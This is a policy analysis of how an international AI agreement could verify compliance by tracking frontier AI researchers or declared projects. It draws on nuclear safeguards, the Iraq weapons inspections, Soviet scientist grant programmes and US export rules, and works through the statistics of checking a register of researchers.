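Material accounting works for uranium because a kilogram that leaves a plant is no longer there, and the same is true of a chip. Knowledge is different because a researcher can teach a training method to someone else and still know it. An inspector could balance a project's roster much as the IAEA balances an inventory. If 200 people were on it in January, 30 joined and 20 left, there should now be 210. The inspector could find a missing name this way, but not what the 20 had learned or whom they had since taught.

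Nuclear material also leaves traces. Inspectors in Iran found particles of enriched uranium, which let them test Iran's account of its past work. A new idea for training a model leaves no comparable trace at a facility.

The IAEA uses a unit called the "effective kilogram" to give more weight to highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment. A kilogram at 90% therefore counts as 0.81 effective kilograms, 324 times as much as a kilogram at 5%, which counts as 0.0025. Limits on routine inspection depend partly on this unit, so the IAEA can put more effort into inspecting material that is closer to use in a weapon.

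A limit on chips would be a rough equivalent of nuclear safeguards. Scher and colleagues would let people keep chips outside monitored facilities only up to the combined computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But counting chips does not show what they are used for. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. Uranium seems a fairer comparison than sarin, because civilian reactors need it too. Safeguards can deal with uranium having both civilian and military uses partly because instruments can measure its enrichment. For AI, the nearest substitute is the amount of computation (FLOP) used in a training run, but algorithmic progress makes that measure less reliable.

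There is no accepted unit for comparing people. A verification authority could count researchers but would have no objective way to decide that one warranted as much attention as 300 others.

Building a nuclear weapon also takes experts, but safeguards can largely leave them alone because even the best designer needs fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for every bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one. A skilled designer might need less, but the amount needed does not fall by a factor of three each year, as the computing needed for a given AI capability is estimated to do.

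Chips can serve the same purpose only while frontier training needs a lot of them. If the number needed became small enough to hide easily, an agreement could no longer assume that experts without declared chips were harmless. The case for leaving people out of an AI agreement is therefore likely to weaken as algorithms improve, unless the agreement lowers its chip limits to match.

Two further rules for nuclear material have no obvious equivalent for people, and the first concerns transfers abroad. A state normally gives at least two weeks' notice before preparing a significant quantity for shipment, and the states involved agree when responsibility passes from one to the other. Under the previous section's example, a researcher who moved from California to London might have several responsible governments or none. A government can delay a shipment until the paperwork is complete, but delaying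 a person would be much harder to justify.

Safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that the material has been used up, has been diluted until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or has become practically impossible to recover. Expertise in AI can also lose its value, perhaps quickly, but nobody could measure when a researcher's knowledge had become harmless, so any end date for covering a person would be a matter of judgement.

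Chips are thus a reasonable match for nuclear material, and a declared training project is closer to the research that states declare under the Additional Protocol, but expertise resembles neither. The nuclear precedent supports building an AI agreement around chips and data centres. It gives much less support for ignoring researchers, because nuclear safeguards rely on a physical bottleneck, and the equivalent bottleneck in AI may not last.

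### From declared sites to the whole state

Someone who favours person-based coverage could reply that safeguards have moved away from individual sites. The IAEA now plans its work in many countries through a "state-level approach", which considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of checking each facility in isolation. By the end of 2018 it had developed such approaches for 130 states (IAEA, 2019). Those states held 97% of the safeguarded nuclear material in states with comprehensive agreements.

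Checking declared sites was not enough, as the reply says, but extending safeguards to the whole state did not mean keeping track of each scientist. The Additional Protocol gave the IAEA more information about buildings, research projects and trade, and let inspectors visit more places. Safeguards broadened without a register of experts, so their history does not show that an AI agreement needs one. The episode in Iran suggests only that inspectors investigating past concealment may need to question the people involved.

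Even with the broader approach, conclusions about a whole state are hard to reach. In 2025, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 138 of these also had additional protocols, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 138. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

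The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, or roughly two for each. For 2024, it reported more than 3,000 activities at over 1,300 locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, acquired more than 2,800 satellite images and verified over 24,000 seals. These figures come from a video shown at the symposium and include no count of interviews. This is consistent with a system that routinely checks objects and places, though it doesn't prove that interviews are rare.

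All of this work depends on access. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's 2026 General Conference that inspectors had carried out no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June. The agency could no longer account continuously for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Person-based coverage would face the same problem, because a government that keeps inspectors out of its facilities can also keep them away from its scientists, at least while the scientists remain in the country.

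### Which safeguards tools could transfer

For a drafter, asking which of the IAEA's methods would work elsewhere may be more useful than asking whether there should be an "IAEA for AI". Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent to each of 24 tools. The equivalents fall into two categories, model development and compute, with no separate category for personnel. This probably reflects how the IAEA works as much as any judgement about AI.

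Krawec discusses three of the tools at length. The one closest to the core of safeguards is the itemised list of nuclear material at a facility, which for AI would become a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because it would require a central body with the power to demand such lists. This obstacle is more institutional than technical, so the rating would presumably rise if states concluded an agreement and created that body. Krawec gives a medium feasibility rating to voluntary reporting by AI companies, an idea modelled on a scheme through which states give the IAEA more information than they have to. Its weakness is that companies can choose what to leave out.

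A database of public information gets the highest rating. The IAEA's version automatically gathers news, government publications, social media posts and scientific articles twice a day, and tags each item with details such as the country, the facility and, where applicable, the publisher or author. Analysts confirm or discard the items and use them in annual reviews of each state's nuclear programme. The IAEA can therefore learn which scientists publish on a sensitive subject even if no state has declared them. However, each analyst covers a set of countries, and Krawec does not describe anyone following individual scientists from job to job.

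Researchers could have an AI version running fairly soon, because they would not need permission from any state or company. Krawec suggests tags for the country, company, AI model and hardware, but does not mention authors. Adding author tags would be easy and would give a verification authority some independent evidence for checking a roster or register. If a researcher's name disappeared from the literature, inspectors might ask why, although people also stop publishing when they change careers or when their employer keeps its research secret.

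Finding people to conduct the interviews may be harder for AI than for nuclear or chemical weapons. An inspector needs enough technical knowledge to recognise an evasive answer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI inspection procedures to need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Former frontier AI researchers would be well qualified, but a verification authority that hired them would have to make sure they did not question former colleagues.

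## What happened when governments and treaties tracked experts themselves?

Nuclear safeguards mostly don't cover experts, but governments have sometimes made rules about them. UN inspectors in Iraq asked for a list of everyone who had worked on its weapons, whatever they were doing by then. This is probably the closest historical case to a person-based register. Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Since 2022, the United States has restricted what its citizens may do for advanced Chinese chip plants, even citizens who live in China.

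### Iraq's lists of weapons personnel

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors left in December 1998 with the job unfinished, and there were no inspections for nearly four years. On 8 November 2002, the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which sent them back with wider powers. The IAEA handled nuclear weapons, and a UN commission called UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

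The UN Security Council resolution let inspectors ask Iraq to name everyone who was working, or had ever worked, on the weapons programmes. It also required Iraq to give them "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wished to interview, in a manner and place of the inspectors' choice. They could hold interviews abroad, with no Iraqi official in the room.

In *An Update on Inspection*, a statement to the Council on 27 January, Blix (2003) explained why he wanted the names. Iraq said it had destroyed its weapons but had few documents to prove it, so the people who had done the work might be able to fill the gaps. He added that it could be useful to learn that they now had peaceful jobs. A register of AI researchers would serve a purpose similar to this second one.

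Iraq supplied about 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, but inspectors already knew of more than 3,500 people associated with those programmes. After Blix complained in Baghdad, Iraq added about 80 names, bringing the total to roughly 14% of the inspectors' figure. The two sides may have used different definitions, since "associated with" a programme could include many junior staff. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) found that the first list left out people Iraq itself had named in an earlier declaration.

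Iraq named more of its specialists after inspectors challenged its lists. In early March, UNMOVIC said that Iraq had named fewer than 132 specialists from its chemical programme, while its own databases held more than 325. Iraq soon sent 183 more names, according to an inspection update on the IAEA website. If none were repeats, the new total would have been close to UNMOVIC's figure, though the two lists may not have contained the same people.

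UNMOVIC could tell the lists were incomplete only because its predecessor had spent the 1990s interviewing Iraqis and collecting documents. A verification authority setting up an AI register would have no such archive and might have to start from published author lists, despite their gaps.

The nuclear list was better. Iraq gave the IAEA the names and current workplaces of 430 key technical staff, which covered the great majority of the essential people, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). Inspectors used the list and interviews to work out who had done what in the group that developed Iraq's uranium-enrichment centrifuges between 1987 and 1991. They found that less than a third of the group still worked at its successor company. The IAEA concluded that the core of Iraq's centrifuge expertise had largely broken up.

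This seems to be the best evidence from Iraq in favour of person-based coverage. Inspectors visiting buildings could see that no centrifuges were running, but they could not tell as directly whether Iraq still had a team able to build them. But a team that has left its old employer may have scattered or may have moved to a secret plant, and a list written by the government cannot show which. The IAEA had other grounds for thinking the team had scattered, because it had carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

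### Why so few Iraqi scientists spoke in private

Private interviews began slowly. The table combines Blix's January statement, UNMOVIC's February report, a United Nations transcript of Blix's 7 March statement, and a final count in Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | Private interviews agreed or held |
|---|---|---|
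| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March (inspectors leave) | 54 | 14 |

At first, everyone UNMOVIC approached insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government's monitoring directorate. Blix suggested that they might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities would object to. Private interviews are difficult in a repressive state because a scientist who has kept quiet cannot prove it afterwards.

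By March the Iraqi government seemed to be encouraging people to attend interviews without an official, but some then asked to tape the conversation, which UNMOVIC did not accept. According to another update on the IAEA website, nine private interviews had gone ahead since 28 February and five had failed over conditions of this kind, the fifth because a chemical researcher insisted on a tape recorder.

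The IAEA was more flexible than UNMOVIC. It interviewed 17 people it had selected, at places it had chosen. They first refused to come without an observer, then agreed to come alone if they could have a tape of the interview, and eventually two agreed to speak without an observer or a tape. The IAEA found most of these interviews significantly helpful. Its count of 17 is not comparable with UNMOVIC's 14, because it includes interviews that UNMOVIC would have refused to hold. A strict privacy rule may produce more candid interviews but fewer of them, so an AI agreement would have to decide whether a taped interview is better than none.

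Interviews abroad might have removed some of the pressure. Blix said on 7 March that he would soon request them, and the IAEA had worked out the arrangements, including asylum for interviewees who wanted it. The inspectors left Iraq 11 days later, before the IAEA had held any such interviews. It had questioned only three Iraqis who were already living in exile.

Iraq provided some of the most useful names too late. It eventually gave inspectors 31 lists of scientists, five of which named people who had handled or destroyed banned materials. Some of these people said they had helped destroy Iraq's anthrax, whose fate was one of the main open questions, but the inspectors had to leave before they could interview them.

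Following a person also led inspectors to a private home, where they found about 3,000 pages of documents, many on enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq replied that researchers sometimes take work home. Blix suspected the documents had been hidden there. They described work from before 1991, so they were not evidence of a current programme, but inspectors who visited only workplaces would have missed them.

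UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes, but the long list of unexplained items was no shorter at the end. Blix warned against concluding that something existed just because it was unaccounted for (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). After the invasion, a US-led search found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The missing names and refused interviews had looked suspicious, but they were poor evidence of an active programme. An AI researcher's refusal to meet inspectors would likewise be little more than a reason to look further.

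Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war and faced the threat of another. Neither the United States nor China would sign an agreement that let inspectors question any citizen in private and take them abroad to do it. Even under that pressure, the lists Iraq supplied were late and incomplete. But the inspections lasted less than four months, and seven of the first ten private interviews took place in a single week. The inspections might have gone much better with another year.

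### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. From 1994 it paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

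Participation was voluntary, and scientists with a weapons background had a reason to declare it because the money was meant for them. In Iraq, by contrast, declaring such a background brought a request for an interview. An agreement that offered AI researchers something in return for registering might get more complete answers than one that only imposed duties.

The grants made the scientists' employment visible because the ISTC had to know whom it was paying and for what. Much of the money went directly into the scientists' bank accounts, and their institutes received a share, as the physicist Frank von Hippel explained in *US research grants are critical to former Soviet weapons scientists* (Physics Today). The ISTC had about 170 staff and supervised projects involving thousands of scientists at more than 700 institutes in Russia and six other former Soviet republics, according to *From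 Russia, with Labs* (The Scientist).

The ISTC combined the person-based and project-based rules. A person's past work made them eligible, but the ISTC learned only about the time they spent on projects it funded. A scientist could have an ISTC grant and remain on the staff of a weapons institute. Physics Today quotes the view that Russia's nuclear cities relieved the Russian budget by putting people they could not pay onto the grants. Von Hippel agreed that it was fair to call the programme welfare, but considered it critically important because a Russian scientist typically earned about $200 a month.

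### Did the grants change what scientists would do?

The main evidence is a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, of the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. Their paper *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports that a fifth of the scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state, such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. These details come from the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2004), a summary of a lecture Ball gave on the results.

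Ball concluded that the programmes worked. Among scientists with Western grants, 12% would consider moving to one of these countries, compared with 25% of those without. These percentages do not quite match her overall figure of 21%, because two groups of equal size would average 18.5%. The summary does not explain the difference, which may come from missing answers or from how the researchers grouped people.

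A larger problem is that nobody assigned the grants at random. Scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects or closer ties to the West, and either could make a job in North Korea less attractive. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the same survey, partly answers this by reporting that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go. If grant-winners were simply more successful scientists, Russian grants should have shown a similar effect. This doesn't rule out the explanation about Western ties, and people who depend on Western money might also be reluctant to tell Western researchers that they would work for Iran. The ISTC programme at the US State Department paid for the survey, which was in effect an evaluation of the programme.

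Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less likely than others to consider such a move. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less likely to consider it. A person-based register built on past work would therefore have identified people with dangerous knowledge but not those most willing to sell it. This suggests that past work on a frontier AI model might be a reasonable guide to someone's abilities but a poor guide to how they will use them, although Russian scientists in a severe economic crisis are a distant comparison.

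Considering a move is also very different from making one. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets so far, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities. Schweitzer had been the ISTC's first director, so he was well informed but not neutral. The ISTC could keep track only of scientists who applied for research grants, so it lost track of those who left for other work. Most were presumably harmless, but the ISTC would have had no routine way of noticing any who were not.

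The scheme lasted in Russia only while the government wanted it. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC and did so in 2015, after which the centre continued from Kazakhstan. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* attributes Moscow's indifference partly to the growing influence of the security services and partly to the commercial success of the Russian nuclear industry. As scientists needed the money less and had less political influence to defend the programme, Western governments lost track of what those scientists were doing.

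An ISTC for AI that paid 2,000 people (an assumed number) $500,000 a year, the low end of Andersson Sundén and colleagues' range for senior frontier engineers, would cost $1 billion a year. Governments could afford that, but the grants would have to compete with very well-paid jobs, whereas the ISTC's competed with pay of $200 a month. A halt agreement might narrow the difference by abolishing many of the best-paid jobs, which would also give researchers more reason to accept a grant.

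### Americans in Chinese chip plants

US export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information, but one section of the Export Administration Regulations, 15 CFR 744.6, applies to what people do. It requires "US persons" to get a licence before supporting certain activities abroad, such as the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even if no American product is involved. Support includes doing a job that the person knows may help the activity. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

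On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended this rule to advanced chips as part of a set of new controls. From 12 October, US persons needed a licence to supply or service items that they knew a Chinese plant would use to develop or produce such chips. For logic chips, the threshold was roughly the 14- to 16-nanometre generation, which dates from the mid-2010s.

Companies reacted almost immediately. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, told its US staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. American equipment makers pulled employees out of Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese memory chip maker. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. These executives had to work out whether they could stay in their jobs. Some Americans at Chinese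 firms reportedly stepped back or left, but there appears to be no reliable total.

A year later, the Commerce Department exempted most individuals working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so coverage came to depend on a person's employer as well as their nationality. The rule no longer stopped an American engineer at ASML from serving Chinese customers, but one at a Chinese firm still needed a licence.

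The US-person rule involves no register. Americans and their employers had to work out for themselves whether it applied to them, and the threat of prosecution made many of them stop work within days. The rule worked without China's agreement or any names from China, a considerable advantage over the Iraqi lists, which depended on the government under inspection. But the United States did not gain a list of affected people, so a verification authority could not use the rule to find out where someone went after being discouraged from taking a job.

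Nationality is also a poor measure of expertise. A Chinese engineer who spends five years at a chip company in California on a temporary visa is a US person during that time, but stops being one on returning to Shanghai. That engineer may know more about advanced chips than most of the Americans the rule still covers. Nationality can also change. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. His reasons may have had nothing to do with export rules.

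An AI agreement could reduce these gaps by having every party apply the same prohibition to its own nationals abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by requiring each party to extend its criminal law on chemical weapons to its nationals anywhere in the world. If the United States and China both did this for AI, Chinese law would cover the engineer in Shanghai, but the prohibition would not cover a Canadian unless Canada also joined.

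The US "deemed export" rule covers foreigners inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese employee, or even discusses it with them, US law treats this as an export to China and may require a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents, published information and much basic research, so a good deal of AI research would fall outside it.

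The employer has to apply for the licence, and the application describes the employee's background and the technology involved. This gives the government something fairly close to a register entry, with the person's name, their job and the controlled knowledge they will receive. But the licence belongs to that employer. If the employee moves to another American company that uses controlled technology, the new employer needs its own licence. If they move back to China, the rule doesn't require them to report where they work next.

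## Which rule is harder to evade?

Person-based coverage is harder to evade when experts leave a declared project for an undeclared one, because it still applies after they resign. Project-based coverage is harder to evade when a developer hides someone inside a declared project, because inspectors can compare the roster with the developer's other records. Neither rule is reliable against a government that runs a secret programme, which is probably what would worry the other parties most.

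The table shows how each rule handles five ways of evading an agreement. The judgements are the author's own and assume that inspectors can visit declared projects, and that the register covers people who have done restricted research or now work in adjacent fields.

| Evasion | Project-based coverage | Person-based coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A developer leaves contributors off a roster | Likely to catch it, if inspectors can see other records | May help, if the register lists the missing people under that employer |
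| A developer keeps a project below the declaration threshold | Misses it | Covers many of the people, but inspectors still have to learn what they are working on |
| Experts resign and join an undeclared project | Records that they left but not where they went | Likely to catch it, if inspectors can check employment independently |
| A government runs a secret programme | Misses it | May produce leads, but the government can falsify the register |
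| A secret programme uses newly trained people | Misses it | Mostly misses it |

### Missing names and changes of job

A developer that left someone off a roster to keep a knowledgeable witness away from inspectors would also have to keep that person out of its other records. Scher suggests requiring high-risk organisations to keep auditable records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and notes that some companies already monitor badge and network logs to catch employees with a secret second job. An engineer who wrote part of the training code but was left off the roster would probably appear somewhere in these records. To hide the engineer, the developer would have to alter several systems consistently and trust everyone on the roster not to mention the omitted colleague.

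Resignations are harder for a project rule to handle. Suppose ten researchers leave a declared project and join a small company that has declared nothing. The project's roster would accurately show that they left, but the verification authority would have no right to ask where they went. Under a person rule, they would have to report their new employer, and inspectors could ask the company why it needs ten people who know how to train frontier models.

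The researchers could lie about their new jobs, but if their government is not part of the scheme, it can check their reports against tax and payroll records. Scher also suggests using financial intelligence to look for suspicious hiring and chip rentals, and running sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project. Stings would hinder real recruiters, because a researcher who received a secret job offer could not be sure who was making it.

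Many researchers would refuse such an offer anyway. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If the number of researchers fell in the same proportion, 50 to 500 out of 5,000 would continue. That could still be enough for a serious project if they all worked together, but most presumably would not.

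### How much can a small project achieve?

A developer that stays below the declaration threshold may not be breaking any rule, unless its work counts as restricted research. How much this matters depends on what people can discover with a few chips.

The earlier estimate that about half of recent innovations needed fewer than eight H100s comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement, so the finding suits his employer's case for restricting research as well as chips, but his method is fairly easy to check. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. Where the papers that introduced them gave enough detail, he estimated the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware that ran them.

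These two measures can differ a great deal. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, including variants trained for comparison, and each model trained on a single machine with eight older chips. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, 16 H100s could do the same computing in about 40 minutes. The experiments for ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but ran on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A threshold in FLOP would have missed both projects, while a limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored hardware would have caught only ZeRO.

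Barnett also considered a cap on total operations. A cap at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would again have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Because MIRI's draft would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, at least half of Barnett's innovations would have been possible on chips that nobody had to declare.

These innovations may have taken more or less computing power than Barnett's figures suggest. Published papers often leave out failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea may not include the later work that showed it was useful in large models. However, researchers at well-funded laboratories had little reason to economise and might have reached the same results with fewer chips. The sample also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. "About half" is therefore only a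 rough indication that small projects can matter.

The hardware used to develop each innovation has also grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s, which would be harder to hide than eight. But researchers may have used more chips simply because they had more, rather than because the work required them. Barnett notes that tight caps could encourage researchers to look for innovations that need less computing.

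The main evidence on the other side is the practitioners' experience, mentioned earlier, that many ideas fail in larger models. Scher also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. A group with eight chips might come up with ten promising methods but need a larger cluster to find out which two would improve a frontier model.

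If the larger cluster is monitored, inspectors have another chance to catch the group. Scher proposes checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for relevant methods that were not previously known. A new method would suggest that someone had done restricted research, even if inspectors had no idea who. This gives some support to project-based coverage, or at least to the project declarations it depends on, because the declared run would reveal work that the roster had missed. Code review would not help if the group had its own large hidden cluster.

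### How large a data centre could a state hide?

Scher considers secret data centres the biggest challenge in verifying restrictions on research. Their owners could use them to test new ideas and to run existing AI models that help with the research.

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher describes a cluster of about eight as effectively undetectable, although he has not analysed this in detail.

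*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, is more cautious about actively concealed facilities. It finds that inspectors could not rule them out with full confidence even at 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it agrees that concealing 100,000 would be difficult. It also estimates an upper limit from production figures. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million can probably be traced too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

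A hidden cluster could reach a million chips only if one owner had collected nearly every untraced chip in the world, so the largest hidden cluster that exists is presumably much smaller. But the same million chips could fill 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 each, and each of those would be more than 1,000 times the size of the eight-chip cluster in Barnett's example.

A violator might instead spread a training run across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of detection methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI advocates a halt, and this conclusion supports its case. The argument also concerns training operations, and a group running small experiments would have less to hide.

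Many of the people needed for a hidden data centre would not be AI researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments looking for chips could interview technicians who know how to build data centres. Neither specimen clause in this report would cover an electrician who had wired a secret facility, because the electrician would not have worked on a declared project or done restricted research. If hidden data centres are the main concern, a register of people who build and operate large clusters might be more useful than one of people who design models.

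### Can anyone verify what the experts are doing?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, makes the most detailed argument against relying on people. A footnote says that monitoring the relevant people is "likely infeasible" and raises serious strategic problems, for reasons given elsewhere in the report.

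They start from the premise that proving something exists is much easier than proving it does not. A government can give a convincing account of what a known team has been doing, but it will find it far harder to show that no other team is doing something forbidden. Inspectors can deal with this fairly well for chips because the supply is limited, so the more chips they account for, the fewer are left for a secret project. A full register of experts would give less reassurance, since there is no accepted list of everyone with the relevant knowledge and a government can train more people.

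Harack and colleagues then consider how a government might show that it manages its researchers as it claims. It could disclose its background checks, its restrictions on travel and contact, the devices researchers may use and the laws that bind them. But inspectors could not know whether it was also using undisclosed threats or loyalty tests. Using AI systems to monitor researchers continuously would not solve the problem either, because someone would still have to prove that no one else was capable of a violation.

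They are sceptical about interviews for similar reasons. An interview helps only if the person knows about the violation and is willing to reveal it. A government can keep most of the people who know away from inspectors and choose the rest for their loyalty. Leaving a name off a roster keeps one person away from inspectors, and Iraq's incomplete lists of weapons personnel had the same effect, whether or not Iraq intended it.

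Harack and colleagues test how far careful design could help by imagining a strong whistleblower scheme. Everyone in a designated group would regularly travel to a secure, neutral place, where they could report a violation without their government knowing who had spoken. Each person might give only a single yes-or-no answer, and the scheme would combine the answers before either side saw them. Even then, the government could hide the work from the group or threaten its members' families.

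Giving inspectors more access might reduce these problems, but states do not want rivals to learn more about their security than an agreement requires. Even the home addresses of key researchers might be sensitive, and in a free-ranging interview, a researcher could reveal much more than whether a violation had occurred. Harack and colleagues therefore think that states would never agree to a strong interview system where the stakes are high.

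This argument is persuasive for secret state programmes but applies much less to private violations. Harack and colleagues say that interviews could give inspectors fairly high certainty when the stakes are low, and they assume that whistleblowing can work in fields such as academic research in open societies. A government that is not hiding anything has no reason to coach researchers who join an undeclared start-up. The report is also based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that states will use AI for highly secret purposes and that an agreement may have to cover those uses.

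MIRI's researchers are more hopeful. Scher and colleagues argue that there are few enough top AI researchers for states to track a significant fraction of them. They count 2,708 people on published contributor lists for six models, and raise the figure to about 5,000 technical staff to allow for companies without such lists. They think the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts are able to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture, and suggests confirming that they are not working on covert national projects.

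The two sides are partly answering different questions. Judging by MIRI's figures, a verification authority could keep a file on everyone important, but Harack and colleagues doubt that it could trust the information in those files. Scher is also one of the Oxford report's many authors, though the report warns that they do not all agree with every claim in it. He and his MIRI colleagues concede that a project with only a few researchers and ordinary hardware might go unnoticed, but they expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large one.

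A small population still makes deception harder. If only 300 people were critical and a secret project took 50 of them, one in six would need a cover story that satisfied former colleagues as well as inspectors. If the project could choose its 50 from 5,000 people, only one in 100 would need a cover story.

### What a check on the register might find

A worked example shows how the size of the register and the quality of the information affect a search. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

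Suppose a register contains 5,000 people and 50 of them secretly join an undeclared project. The verification authority compares each person's reported job with publications, travel and other records, and flags anyone whose job does not seem to match them. The check flags 90% of the people on the secret project. It also flags 5% of everyone else, because honest people also stop publishing, take long holidays and work for companies with uninformative names.

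The check would flag 45 of the 50 project members and about 248 of the other 4,950 people. Although the check is quite accurate, only 45 of the 293 flags, or about 15%, would be correct, because honest people far outnumber project members.

The table also shows two less favourable cases. In the first, the register covers 70,000 people, roughly the number who attend the top AI conferences, according to Scher and colleagues. In the second, the register covers 5,000 people, as before, but the government running the project provides convincing false employers, so the check flags only 10% of the project's members.

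| Case | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people, honest records | 45 | 248 | About 15% |
| 70,000 people, honest records | 45 | 3,498 | About 1.3% |
| 5,000 people, false employers | 5 | 248 | About 2% |

A flag is therefore a reason to interview someone, but very weak evidence that they have done anything wrong. If there were no secret project, the check would still flag 250 of the 5,000 people, so the authority could not tell from a total of about 250 whether a well-hidden project existed.

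The value of the interviews depends partly on how many the authority can hold. At an assumed 20 a week, it could interview everyone flagged from the smaller register in about 15 weeks. Interviewing those flagged from the larger register would take nearly three and a half years, by which time the project might be finished. If the authority could agree on which few hundred people matter most, it would do better to start with them.

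But inspectors do not need to catch every member of the project. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of giving something away in an interview, independently of the others. If inspectors interview 45 members, there is about a 99% chance that at least one does. If false employers keep all but five members from being flagged, that chance falls to 41%. A register could therefore be worth having even if 85% of its flags were false, provided that inspectors interviewed enough project members.

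The assumption that the chances are independent favors the inspectors. A government that chose its 50 people for their loyalty and taught them all the same story might reduce everyone's chance of a slip to almost nothing. The objections of Harack and colleagues matter most in this case, because more interviews would not help much against people who had all prepared for them. False employers and loyal staff would also tend to occur together, because the same government would arrange both.

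Honest people can also look suspicious in an interview. If inspectors wrongly doubted 10% of the 248 innocent people flagged from the smaller register, they would have about 25 false suspects. Inspectors should therefore seek information they can check, such as a building's address or a supplier's name, and give little weight to whether someone seemed nervous.

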